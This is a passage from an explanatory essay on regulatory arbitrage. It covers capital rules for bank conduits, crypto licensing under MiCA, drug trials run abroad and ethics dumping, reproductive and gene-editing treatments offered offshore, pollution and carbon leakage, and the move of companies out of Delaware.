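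Unlike a conduit, this arrangement moves real risk away from the bank, because the fund's investors lose their $50 before the bank loses anything. A lower capital requirement is therefore reasonable. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2025), in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, argue that capital rules make lending to such funds more profitable for banks than lending to the companies themselves. They also find that the funds they study are well capitalised by banking standards. Whether the discount is too generous depends on how large the funds' losses could become in a severe recession, and on how many funds borrow from the same few banks.

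### Choosing a regulator for crypto firms

Some firms face the same rules wherever they go but can choose which regulator applies them. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA), a crypto exchange or other service provider needs a licence from one member state's regulator, and can then serve customers in all 27. A firm whose customers are mostly French and German can therefore apply in Malta. It cannot avoid the rules without giving up the European market, but it can look for a regulator that will check its application less closely. A national regulator has some reason to be accommodating, because its country gains the firm's jobs and fees while most of the customers at risk live elsewhere.

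Malta drew attention by licensing firms early. According to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*, a senior regulatory official told Reuters in June 2025 of doubts that one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many licences so quickly and still check them properly. The following month, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published a review of how Malta had handled one licence.

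ESMA found that Malta fully met expectations on staffing and resources, fell slightly short on supervision, and only partially met them on licensing, the lowest of the three grades it gave. BusinessNow.mt reports that several "material issues" were still unresolved when Malta granted the licence. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers could not see why the regulator had not made the firm fix key deficiencies first. A regulator has most power over a firm before it grants the licence, because the firm cannot start the licensed business until then.

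The Maltese regulator, the MFSA, points out that it had supervised crypto firms since 2018 under a similar national law. This fairly explains some of its speed, and ESMA agreed that it had the necessary expertise. The review shows that a regulator can grant access to the whole EU before finishing its checks, but because it covered only one licence in one country, it cannot show that Malta was more lenient than its neighbours or that firms went there for leniency.

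In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making ESMA the direct supervisor of all licensed crypto service providers (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision*, 2025). Firms could then no longer choose their supervisor. In October 2026 the member states' finance ministers backed a narrower version, in which only the most significant cross-border firms would move to ESMA straight away (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026).

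Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels consultancy, estimates their number at ten to fifteen and complains that a board of national regulators could still pause most of ESMA's decisions. The European Central Bank has since backed giving ESMA the power to license and penalise crypto firms, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). The ministers still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Their version would cover the firms with the most customers, but smaller ones could still choose their regulator.

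### Remedies that look past legal form

Consolidated supervision makes one regulator responsible for a whole financial group, so the group gains nothing by moving a trade from one subsidiary to another. This works only if the regulator has the staff and authority to examine all of the group. AIG's regulator was too small and inexperienced to judge the company's derivatives business in London, and Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

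A substance-over-form test classifies an arrangement by who would lose money if it failed, whatever the contract is called. American accounting authorities introduced one for conduits in 2003, after the energy company Enron had used similar structures to hide its debts. Banks then generally had to put their conduits' assets on their own balance sheets, but a bank could keep them off by selling the conduit's expected loss (the likelihood of default multiplied by the loss if default occurred) to somebody else.

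Suppose a conduit has $100 of assets and a 0.2% chance of losing half of them. The expected loss is 10 cents. By selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the first 10 cents of losses, the bank could take the whole $100 off its books. If a crisis then cost the conduit $10, the investor would lose 10 cents and the bank $9.90. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that such notes amounted to about 0.1% of conduits' assets. Citibank used this method to restructure two conduits with $93bn of paper, and kept less than $1bn of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

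American bank regulators weakened the test further in July 2004 by letting banks leave conduit assets out of their main capital calculation, even when the accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet. Conduits had stopped growing while the accounting reform was pending, and they began to grow again once the exemption was in place. Regulators withdrew the exemption in 2010, when a new accounting test also took effect, based on who controlled a conduit and who might have to bear significant losses. The new test is harder to satisfy with a token sale because it covers bad outcomes as well as average ones. Spain and Portugal had relied on a simpler rule, which required the same capital for the same assets wherever a bank held them.

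Regulation by activity applies rules based on what a firm does, whatever kind of firm it is. Under the Commission's crypto proposal, for example, a firm that offers crypto services without a special crypto licence, as some banks are allowed to, would stay under its national supervisor. If crypto became its main business, ESMA would supervise it instead.

The Basel III bank rules, agreed after the crisis, use a related idea to stop the kind of leakage found in Britain. When a country requires extra capital during a lending boom, other countries' regulators apply that requirement to their own banks' loans there. The extra requirement depends on where the borrower is, so a foreign bank cannot avoid it by lending through a branch, although it still does not cover shadow banks.

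All of these remedies work better if countries adopt them together, but Riles doubts that regulators can rely on making every country's rules the same. Negotiations are slow and contentious, and because countries change their laws at different speeds, the process opens new gaps. Riles would instead use conflict of laws, the long-established body of law that decides which country's law governs a dispute with links to several. It needs no new treaty, and regulators and courts could use it to decide when American law should govern a trade booked in London. That might have helped with AIG, but not with an American bank's conduit, because the bank, the guarantee and the lenient capital rule were all in the United States.

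## Moving the activity itself: clinical trials and biotechnology abroad

A clinical trial is harder to move than a contract or a patent because it needs local doctors, hospitals and patients. But drug companies still do much of their research outside the countries where they expect to earn most of their money. A government's control over that research depends largely on whether the company has to submit the results to that government for approval.

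### Why companies test drugs abroad

Companies may go abroad to cut costs, reach more patients, start sooner, or avoid an ethical or legal bar at home. Staff and hospitals cost less in many countries, and a larger pool of patients lets a company finish a big trial sooner. Sometimes most of the patients live elsewhere. Penpulimab, for example, treats a cancer of the upper throat that is much more common in southern China than in the United States. Only 1% of the 421 people in its main trials were in the United States, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*.

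How soon a trial can start depends partly on the country's rules. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must file an application and give the FDA 30 days to check that the trial is reasonably safe. The requirement comes from a ban on shipping unapproved drugs in interstate commerce, so it does not cover a trial run entirely abroad. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator.

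Running large trials abroad saves less time than companies' complaints suggest. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about their main cancer trials from 2020 to 2025. The first American site opened a median of 124 days after the company settled the trial's design, compared with 308 days for sites elsewhere. The companies then needed another 309 days to open three-quarters of their American sites, but only 34 to 126 days in other regions. Adding these medians gives only a rough total, but the sums suggest about 430 days in the United States and 340 to 430 elsewhere. The companies blamed delays more on budget negotiations, short-staffed hospitals and repeated reviews by local committees than on any strict standard.

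The clearest case of regulatory arbitrage is a company that goes abroad because an ethics committee, regulator or legislature at home would refuse the research. A company that goes abroad for a faster start may also be engaged in arbitrage, if it saves time through a lighter review. A company that goes for cheaper nurses or more patients is not, since it would go even if every country had the same rules. Figures for foreign trials combine all three cases.

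### How much research takes place abroad

The first thorough count was *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It covered the drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the applications with usable records, 80% included foreign data, and 78% of the participants and 54% of the trial sites were outside the United States. Without one Swedish trial of almost 83,000 people, the participant figure would be about 69%. Western Europe accounted for 58% of the foreign participants, so most lived in rich countries with capable regulators.

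The foreign share does not seem to have grown much since then. Nearly two-thirds of participants in the trials behind approvals from 2015 to 2019 were outside the United States, according to ACRP's *FDA Report Highlights Importance of Clinical Trial Participants Outside United States* (2020). The FDA's figures for the 46 new drugs it approved in 2025 add up to about 26,000 participants, about 66% of them outside the United States. People often quote only the share for cancer drugs, which was 80%, but trials of some other drugs took place entirely in the United States. These counts cover different kinds of products and trials, so they can show only a rough trend.

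For the 2008 approvals, FDA inspectors visited 45 of 6,485 foreign trial sites, or 0.7%, compared with 1.9% of American sites. They inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had 13,628 participants.

No comparable share exists for recent years because the FDA keeps no complete list of the people and organisations that run trials. *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 28% of the FDA's inspections of drug research between late 2011 and March 2023 were abroad. The yearly total fell from 976 in 2017 to 537 in 2022 because of the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* reports that the agency classified 609 inspections of the doctors who run trials that year, but does not separate foreign from domestic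 ones.

### Ethics dumping and the Trovan trial

Ethics dumping means doing research abroad, usually in a poorer country, that an ethics committee at home would refuse. The Embassy of Good Science's *Research Ethics in a Global Environment* notes that researchers may do this on purpose, or through ignorance and cultural misunderstanding. The term is therefore broader than regulatory arbitrage, which is deliberate.

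In the best-known case, the American drug company Pfizer sent a team to Kano, in northern Nigeria, to test a new antibiotic, Trovan, during a severe meningitis epidemic in 1996. The team enrolled 200 sick children at a hospital there and gave half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, an established treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Others were left deaf, blind, paralysed or brain-damaged, all of which meningitis itself can cause.

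The trial included too few children for the deaths to show whether Trovan was better or worse than ceftriaxone. The families also alleged that Pfizer had given the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer said that the dose was sufficient and that the children in its trial survived more often than other patients in the epidemic.

The main dispute was about consent. Pfizer said that nurses had explained the trial in Hausa, the local language, and that parents had agreed orally because many could not read. Parents said nobody had told them that it was an experiment, or that Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, was offering proven treatment free at the same hospital. Pfizer had a letter of approval from the ethics committee of another hospital in Kano, but the letter was backdated, and that hospital had no ethics committee when the trial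 began.

In 2001 Nigerian families sued Pfizer in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, an American law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. An appeals court ruled in 2009 that the case could proceed, because international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. That year Pfizer agreed to pay $75m to settle claims by Kano state, including a fund of up to $35m for participants. It settled with the families in 2011 and admitted no wrongdoing. The first four families to receive money from the fund got $175,000 each, 15 years after the drug trial. No court decided whether the parents had consented. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the statute does not normally apply to conduct abroad, which would make a similar case much harder to bring today.

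The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and restricted its use in 1999 after reports of liver failure. In Kano, distrust caused by the trial contributed to a boycott of polio vaccination in 2003, so the trial also harmed children who had not taken part in it.

### A harder case from India

From the late 1990s, researchers in India ran three trials of cheap screening for cervical cancer. The US National Cancer Institute funded one and the Gates Foundation funded the other two. The researchers offered screening to women in some areas but not others, then compared deaths. The unscreened groups contained 138,624 women, and 254 of them died of cervical cancer.

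An American ethics committee would hardly have allowed this in the United States, where screening had been routine for decades. Eric Suba, an American pathologist, argued that doctors already knew that screening saved lives and that the researchers could have compared one screening method with another. American officials also criticized what the researchers in Mumbai had told the women about alternatives.

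The researchers defended the trials on the grounds that India had no national screening programme, so women in the unscreened groups received the care they would have had anyway. They also argued that the country needed a test that did not depend on laboratories it lacked. In the Mumbai trial, health workers with brief training applied vinegar to the cervix and looked for abnormal patches. Deaths from cervical cancer were 31% lower among the women offered this test. The trial would have made no sense in the United States, but it produced a large benefit for Indian patients.

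The Kano trial lacked a valid ethics review, which is a serious failure by any country's standards. It is much less clear that the Indian trials were dumping. A useful first test is whether a committee at home would refuse the trial, but this wrongly rules out some research that answers a local question. The test also gives no reason to object to the many foreign trials that use the same design and safeguards as trials in America or Europe.

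### Codes, funders and local committees

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for doctors doing research, in 1964. The 2024 revision requires ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country to approve international research. It also requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with limited exceptions. Critics and defenders of the Indian trials disagree about essentially this point. The declaration binds a company only where a law, a contract or a medical journal's policy gives it force, because it is not a treaty.

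The European Commission made a similar code, TRUST (2018), a mandatory reference document for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme at the time. The code says researchers should seek local ethics review even if a committee at home has approved the project. They should also not take research to a poorer country if a richer one severely restricts or prohibits it, although the code allows exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease found mainly there. Drug companies spending their own money can ignore the code, since only applicants for the grants have to take it seriously.

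Pamela Andanda, who helped develop the code, argues in *Why values* that ethics dumping keeps appearing in new forms despite the growing number of codes and checklists, and that researchers need to share the values behind them. Shared values may help with researchers who do harm through ignorance, but they offer little protection against a company that has chosen a country because nobody there will check.

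Review by the host country can stop a bad trial before anyone takes part, whatever the sponsor's nationality or funding. Nigeria set up a national research ethics committee after the Trovan affair and issued a national code in 2007. But local committees vary in staff and expertise, and a committee at a hospital that earns money from trials has a reason to be lenient, as does a national regulator that licenses crypto firms for the whole EU.

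### When the results have to come home

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States needs FDA approval, and its application must include trial data. This market-access leverage lets the FDA set conditions for trials in countries where it has no authority over the hospitals. If a trial took place outside its application system, the agency accepts the data only if the researchers followed "good clinical practice", an international standard for running trials and recording their results. An independent ethics committee must have approved and monitored the trial, participants must have given informed consent, and the FDA must be able to inspect the site if it thinks this necessary.

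Until 2008 the FDA required such trials to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. *Human Subject Protection* (FDA, 2008) replaced that requirement with good clinical practice. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports health advocates' objection that this weakened ethical protection. The change freed the agency from newer versions of the declaration, which were stricter about placebos and treating participants after a trial. But ethics review and consent remained compulsory, so a trial like the one in Kano would still not meet the agency's requirements.

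The conditions work mainly because a company can lose far more from having its data rejected than it saves through careless procedures. Suppose careless consent procedures save $5m, and a rejection would delay a $300m-a-year drug by a year. Even a 2% chance of rejection has an expected cost of $6m, more than the saving.

That chance can be higher than 2% even with so few inspections, because the FDA usually inspects three to five of the doctors who ran the trials in an application for a new brand-name drug, and picks them partly by risk. If a trial has 100 sites and inspectors choose four at random, they have only a 4% chance of visiting a single site with forged consent forms. If the company neglected consent at half of its sites, the chance of visiting at least one of them is 94%. Inspections are therefore much better at deterring widespread neglect by a company than at catching one dishonest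 doctor.

According to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), the application for penpulimab relied partly on a trial that took place only in China, and FDA inspectors checked three of the doctors who ran the trial before the agency approved the drug in April 2025. American law gave the FDA no power to enter a Chinese hospital, but the company had to arrange access because it wanted to sell the drug in America.

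A host government can break this arrangement by keeping inspectors out. In September 2026, senior FDA officials warned companies not to rely on data from sites the agency had been unable to inspect, and promised more foreign inspections, including of early trials. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that the warning followed three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, after which two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the site. The officials did not go that far, and wrote that many foreign institutions produce data "of the highest quality" and that the agency relies on it.

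The administration also wants to bring early trials back to the United States, and has proposed halving the application fee for some drugs with an early trial there. Stricter inspection serves that aim and also protects patients. The FDA also has a scientific reason to want American participants, because a drug may work differently in another population or alongside different standard care. *Acceptance of Clinical Studies Conducted in Nonus Settings by the FDA* reports that for five approvals in 2023, or 9%, fewer than 5% of the patients in the main trials were American. According to *North American Enrollment in Clinical Trials*, more recent decisions suggest that having too few American patients could now prevent an approval.

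The FDA's conditions leave a large gap because the agency may never learn of an early foreign trial if the drug fails and the company abandons it without filing an application. The inspector general raised this concern in 2010, when companies were running more early trials outside the FDA's system. Participants in those trials face the greatest uncertainty about a drug's safety, yet they depend almost entirely on the host country for protection.

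### Treatments that do not have to come home

A clinic abroad that treats paying visitors does not need approval from regulators in their home countries, because the visitors travel to the treatment and bring back no product that would need approval.

John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, used this route for mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Zhang's patient, a Jordanian woman, carried a mitochondrial mutation and had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal brain disease. His team removed the nucleus from a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, replaced it with the nucleus from the patient's egg, and fertilised the resulting egg with her husband's sperm. A boy was born in April 2016.

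In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the FDA's budget that forbids the agency to consider any application for research that involves creating or modifying a human embryo with a heritable genetic change. Such research cannot lawfully go ahead without an application, so the clause barred the procedure in the United States. Zhang's team had to move only the last step abroad. It did the laboratory work in New York, then transferred the embryo to the mother's womb in Mexico, where Zhang said "there are no rules".

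Two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, later argued that Mexico did have rules and the procedure broke them. Federal regulations allowed research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility, which was not this patient's problem. If they are right, Zhang had found weak enforcement rather than a permissive law. In a 2017 letter, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique and said that exporting the embryo had also been unlawful, but it imposed no fine.

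The boy appeared healthy, and the tissues doctors tested carried the mutation in about 2% to 9% of their mitochondrial DNA. His parents then declined further routine testing, so doctors learned little about long-term safety from the case. Britain had legalised the technique in 2015 and requires a regulator to approve each patient. This route took years longer but produced better evidence. The first licensed British clinic reported eight births in 2025 and a programme to follow the children's health.

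Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers companies a choice of law. Honduras authorised such zones in 2013 and let them write many of their own rules. A medical company in Próspera can adopt the regulations of an approved foreign country or propose its own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has sold a gene therapy there for about $25,000. The company injects rings of DNA that make the customer's cells produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Minicircle would have to show in controlled trials that the therapy was safe and effective before selling it in the United States.

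After a change of government, the Honduran Congress repealed the law authorizing the zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera continued to operate and brought an investment claim against Honduras for nearly $11bn, about a third of the country's yearly output. Withdrawing a permissive regime can therefore be expensive for a small country once foreign investors have relied on it.

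### Companies that want to edit embryos

Editing an embryo's genes changes the DNA that the child will pass on. American rules prohibit it in embryos that could become babies (NPR, 2025). Undark (2026) reported that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were nevertheless considering using it in pregnancies. Press reports in 2025 said Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible location, and linked Bootstrap Bio with Honduras.

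Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which announced that it would operate only in the United States. Instead of moving abroad, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The center, which campaigns against embryo editing, calls this a way around federal prohibitions. It would be jurisdiction shopping within one country, and risky, because a state cannot lift a federal ban.

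Origin gives up little for now by promising to stay. In September 2026 it was still testing its technology on cells in New York, where privately funded laboratory work of this kind is legal (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). The federal bar matters only when a company wants to start a pregnancy, and Zhang's case shows that a team can do that abroad without moving its laboratory.

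### Permissive places that changed their rules

A country's tolerance can end quickly after a scandal. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried weak penalties. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. A company that had planned to rely on the weak penalties would have had to find another country.

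India tightened its rules on clinical trials in 2013, after reports of deaths and poor consent procedures led to a case in its Supreme Court. Companies had to compensate people injured in trials, and researchers had to record some consent interviews on video. The number of new trials fell sharply, which suggests some sponsors had valued the lighter rules. But delays and confusion over compensation also drove away trials that met international standards. In 2019 India set deadlines for the regulator's decisions and clarified the compensation rules, but kept the requirements for ethics review and consent.

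## How often firms move, and whether standards fall as a result

Warnings about a race to the bottom often conflate the claim that firms move in response to rules with the claim that governments then lower their standards. Firms can move without standards falling. For example, some sponsors of clinical trials left India after 2013, but India largely kept its standards.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. A regulatory race requires firms to move across borders to where regulation costs them less, and governments to write their rules with those moves in mind. The survey found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

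A government has little reason to cut standards if few firms would move in response. Suppose two states each have industry worth 10 and a pollution rule worth 3 to their residents. If one state repeals its rule and draws half of the other's industry, it gains 5, loses 3 and ends up 2 ahead. The other state loses 5, which it can win back by repealing its own rule. Both then have the industry they started with but are 3 worse off, which is why economists describe this race to the bottom as a prisoner's dilemma. But if repeal would draw only a tenth of the other state's industry, the first state would gain 1 and lose 3, so it has reason to keep its rule.

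Carruthers and Lamoreaux more often found a pattern resembling the sorting that the economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956, in which towns offer different combinations of taxes and services and households move to the town that suits them. Regulation could sort firms in a similar way. A steel town might accept smoke in return for jobs while a resort bans it, and each would attract different firms. The differences last because residents want different things. The result is efficient only if firms and people can move freely, know what each place offers and have many places to choose from, conditions that Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, considers rare. Pollution must also stay where it is produced. Carruthers and Lamoreaux attribute the pattern they found to political pressures inside each jurisdiction, so it could arise without anyone moving, and it need not be efficient.

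### Factories and pollution rules

The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules push dirty industries to places with lax ones. Radaelli quotes a review by the economist Arik Levinson, which concluded that "regulations do not matter to site choice". Labour costs, access to markets, an existing industrial base and local opposition to new plants mattered more. Multinationals also often find it cheaper to run every plant to the strictest standard they face than to follow different standards at different plants.

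Many of those older studies compared places at a single moment, which can hide the effect of strict rules on where industry locates. Industrial regions attract factories for other reasons and then pass strict rules because the air is dirty, so strict rules and factories appear together. Later research followed the same places over time and did find that industry moved. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, studied the effects of the American Clean Air Act, which imposes tougher rules on counties that fail federal air standards. Between 1972 and 1987, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties that met the standards. Some of those jobs went to other American counties, so the national loss was smaller.

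Fewer firms seem to have gone abroad. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010) found that the same law led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Contrary to the pollution-haven hypothesis, these firms did not favour developing countries.

Averages can hide serious harm in a single industry. In 2008 the United States cut its limit on airborne lead by 90 percent. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that battery recycling then grew in Mexico, and that more babies born near the Mexican plants had a low birth weight. Used batteries are easy to truck across the border, and the recycled lead can be trucked back.

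### Carbon leakage in Europe

Since 2005 the EU has made power stations and large factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If the cost drives production abroad, emissions rise there, which is called carbon leakage.

Multinationals should find it easiest to move emissions abroad, since they already have plants there. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined the emissions that 1,122 companies reported for each region of the world between 2007 and 2014. The 261 companies covered by the EU's carbon permit scheme did not shift emissions out of Europe relative to the others, even to countries with lax climate policies. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar ones outside it. The scheme cut participants'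 emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in economic activity and no sign that firms had outsourced carbon-intensive production.

This is good evidence about the scheme as it then operated, when it imposed low costs on firms. A permit cost less than €30 throughout the years the multinational study covers, and the EU gave manufacturers many of their permits free, partly because they had warned that they would leave. The results do not show how firms would respond to a much higher price without free permits.

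### How often money changes a location decision

American states and cities offer companies tax breaks and grants to build or stay there. A subsidy of $1m should affect a firm's choice about as much as a rule that costs it $1m, so research on subsidies indicates how readily firms would move to avoid a rule.

Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. The rest would have made a similar decision anyway. If a state gives $1m to each of 100 firms, it changes between 2 and 25 decisions, at a cost of $4m to $50m each. Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate the effect. American states also share a language, a currency and a national market, so a firm should find it easier to choose another state than another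 country.

A very costly rule could still have large effects, because Bartik's range is for typical incentives, which are small compared with a company's wage bill.

### Data rules that attract investment

Some rules attract investment. More than 170 countries and autonomous regions restrict sending personal data abroad. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracks data-centre openings from 2010 to 2024 in 158 countries, 71 of which adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's during that time. It compares openings before and after each change with openings in countries that had not yet adopted such rules.

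Across all the countries that tightened their rules, the estimated increase was about 0.7 data centres a year, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers, and so handle more personal data, it was 1.3 a year, a rise of a third. Data centres for mining cryptocurrency, which need no personal data, showed no response, so a general building boom or a government push for data centres is a less likely explanation. Openings did not fall in neighbouring countries either.

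The result for consumer economies could be due to chance, because the study tested several groups of countries. It was no longer statistically significant after a correction for this, although it was significant when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. They also acknowledge that governments might have tightened their rules just when they expected investment to rise.

This explanation fits the rest of the evidence on attachment points. Strict rules make computing more expensive, so firms may do less in total, but they must do more inside the country. The rules attach to data about local customers, so a firm can escape them only by giving up those customers, which may cost more than building a data centre there.

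### Why paper moves more than plants

Firms have moved registrations and accounts on a much larger scale than factories. Owners register 70% of the world's shipping tonnage outside their own countries, multinationals book about a third of their foreign profits in tax havens, and banks expanded fastest from strictly regulated countries into lenient ones. These positions built up over decades, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 5.3% rise in foreign assets after the Clean Air Act. But the contrast also appears within single companies, such as the multinationals that book far more profit in Ireland than the wages they pay there would suggest.

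We can learn little from studies of factories about how firms respond to rules that depend on where they are incorporated, or from the growth of open registries about rules that depend on where a laboratory is located. Much of the disagreement over whether firms flee regulation comes from generalising from one kind of rule to the other.

### Whether governments lower their standards

Radaelli's review found that governments seldom compete through regulation for long, even where conditions favour it. The political scientist Susanne Schmidt found that France and Germany did very little to undercut each other's rules on insurance and road haulage, although the EU's principle of mutual recognition might be expected to encourage this. Under that principle, a firm that meets its home country's rules can generally sell in other EU countries. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos compared thirteen areas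 of global regulation and found that labour, safety and environmental standards had mostly risen.

Some evidence does suggest that standards fall, particularly in enforcement. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when other countries weakened their labour standards, a country tended to weaken its own. The link was stronger for how governments applied their laws than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. Countries may also have changed together for other reasons, such as a shared recession. Still, research that examines only written laws could miss a race to the bottom in enforcement.

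### Delaware and the market for company charters

American company law is a good test of whether competition between states raises or lowers standards, because a company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business. That state's law governs the relationship between the company's managers and shareholders. Reincorporating in another state takes little more than a board decision, a shareholder vote and some filings. Delaware, long the most popular choice, gets a large part of its revenue from companies incorporated there.

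In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". He argued that managers choose where to incorporate, so states compete by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for a company's shares if the law protected shareholders poorly. The company would then struggle to raise money, and a rival could buy it cheaply and replace the managers, so states had a reason to write good law.

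Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, points out that both sides thought competition made the law laxer, and differed only on whether laxer law was worse. Research on share values has not settled that question. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than comparable ones elsewhere, which supported Winter, but Guhan Subramanian later found that only small companies had this advantage and that it had disappeared after 1996.

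*The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2020) argues that states usually copy one another instead of racing to either extreme. A state that adopts a widespread law can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies already know the law, it fits with the laws of other states, and Congress is less likely to intervene. The resulting laws are tolerable but may keep states from adopting better ones.

Recent departures from Delaware cast doubt on these theories. In January 2024 the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, struck down Elon Musk's $56bn pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that year. *DExit* (Jetley and Mulford, 2025) counted moves by listed companies worth more than $250m. Delaware gained five and lost one across 2022 and 2023, then gained five and lost 16 from January 2024 to June 2025.

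The companies that left Delaware complained mostly of lawsuits and unpredictable judges. The savings in fees were too small to explain the moves. TripAdvisor said it paid about $250,000 a year in Delaware and would pay under $2,000 in Nevada, a trivial saving for a company of its size. In 10 of the 16 companies that left, one owner held at least a third of the votes, and such owners had the most to gain from weaker rules on deals between a company and its controlling shareholder.

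In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which weakened those rules. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, the law protects directors and controlling shareholders from damages over a deal if independent directors or the minority shareholders approve it in the required way. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law for the state, says legislators passed it amid concern that companies might relocate, and that supporters wanted to protect the revenue the state gets from those companies. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. Nevada and Texas also passed laws to attract or keep companies, according to Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporations* (2026).

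Both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions were therefore met, and a small number of departures was enough to lower standards. Mayer Brown (2026) counts about 60 listed companies that changed their legal home in the two years from January 2024, roughly half of which left Delaware.

It is unclear whether the new law has worked. MercadoLibre, a Latin American online retailer, dropped its planned move to Texas after the law passed. But by June 2026, 17 companies had sought to move from Delaware to Texas that season, according to Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026), and Dell's shareholders approved such a move. *DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, puts Delaware's share of companies newly listed on the stock market at just under 62% in 2025, down from over 80% in the previous three years. However, *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*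 (Verstein, 2026) finds that new incorporations in Delaware rose sharply in 2025, both in number and relative to other states. Most new corporations are private, so incorporations can rise even while Delaware loses listed companies.

The episode fits Cary's account better than Winter's. Winter's argument relies on the threat of a takeover, but owners with enough votes to block one led the departures. The companies that followed may be different. Glass Lewis found that only 29% of reincorporations in the second half of 2025 involved a significant or controlling shareholder, compared with 55% in the spring. Delaware's law also moved closer to its rivals' laws, as Magnuson would expect, but by becoming more lenient. Nobody has yet measured how much the change costs minority shareholders.

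### Rules that governments never pass

Nearly all of this research covers rules that governments adopted. If legislators drop a bill because they expect firms to leave, no firm moves, so researchers have no departures to count. Suppose ten states consider the same rule. Seven drop it because the affected industry could easily leave. The other three pass it, and a researcher who studies them finds few departures. That finding is correct for those three states but understates how many firms would have left the other seven if they had passed the rule.

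Swire recounts that, in the early twentieth century, northern industrial states in the US held back from stricter child labour laws because they feared losing factories to the South, where child labour was still legal. A count of factory moves would not have shown that this fear was holding back legislation. Congress eventually set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

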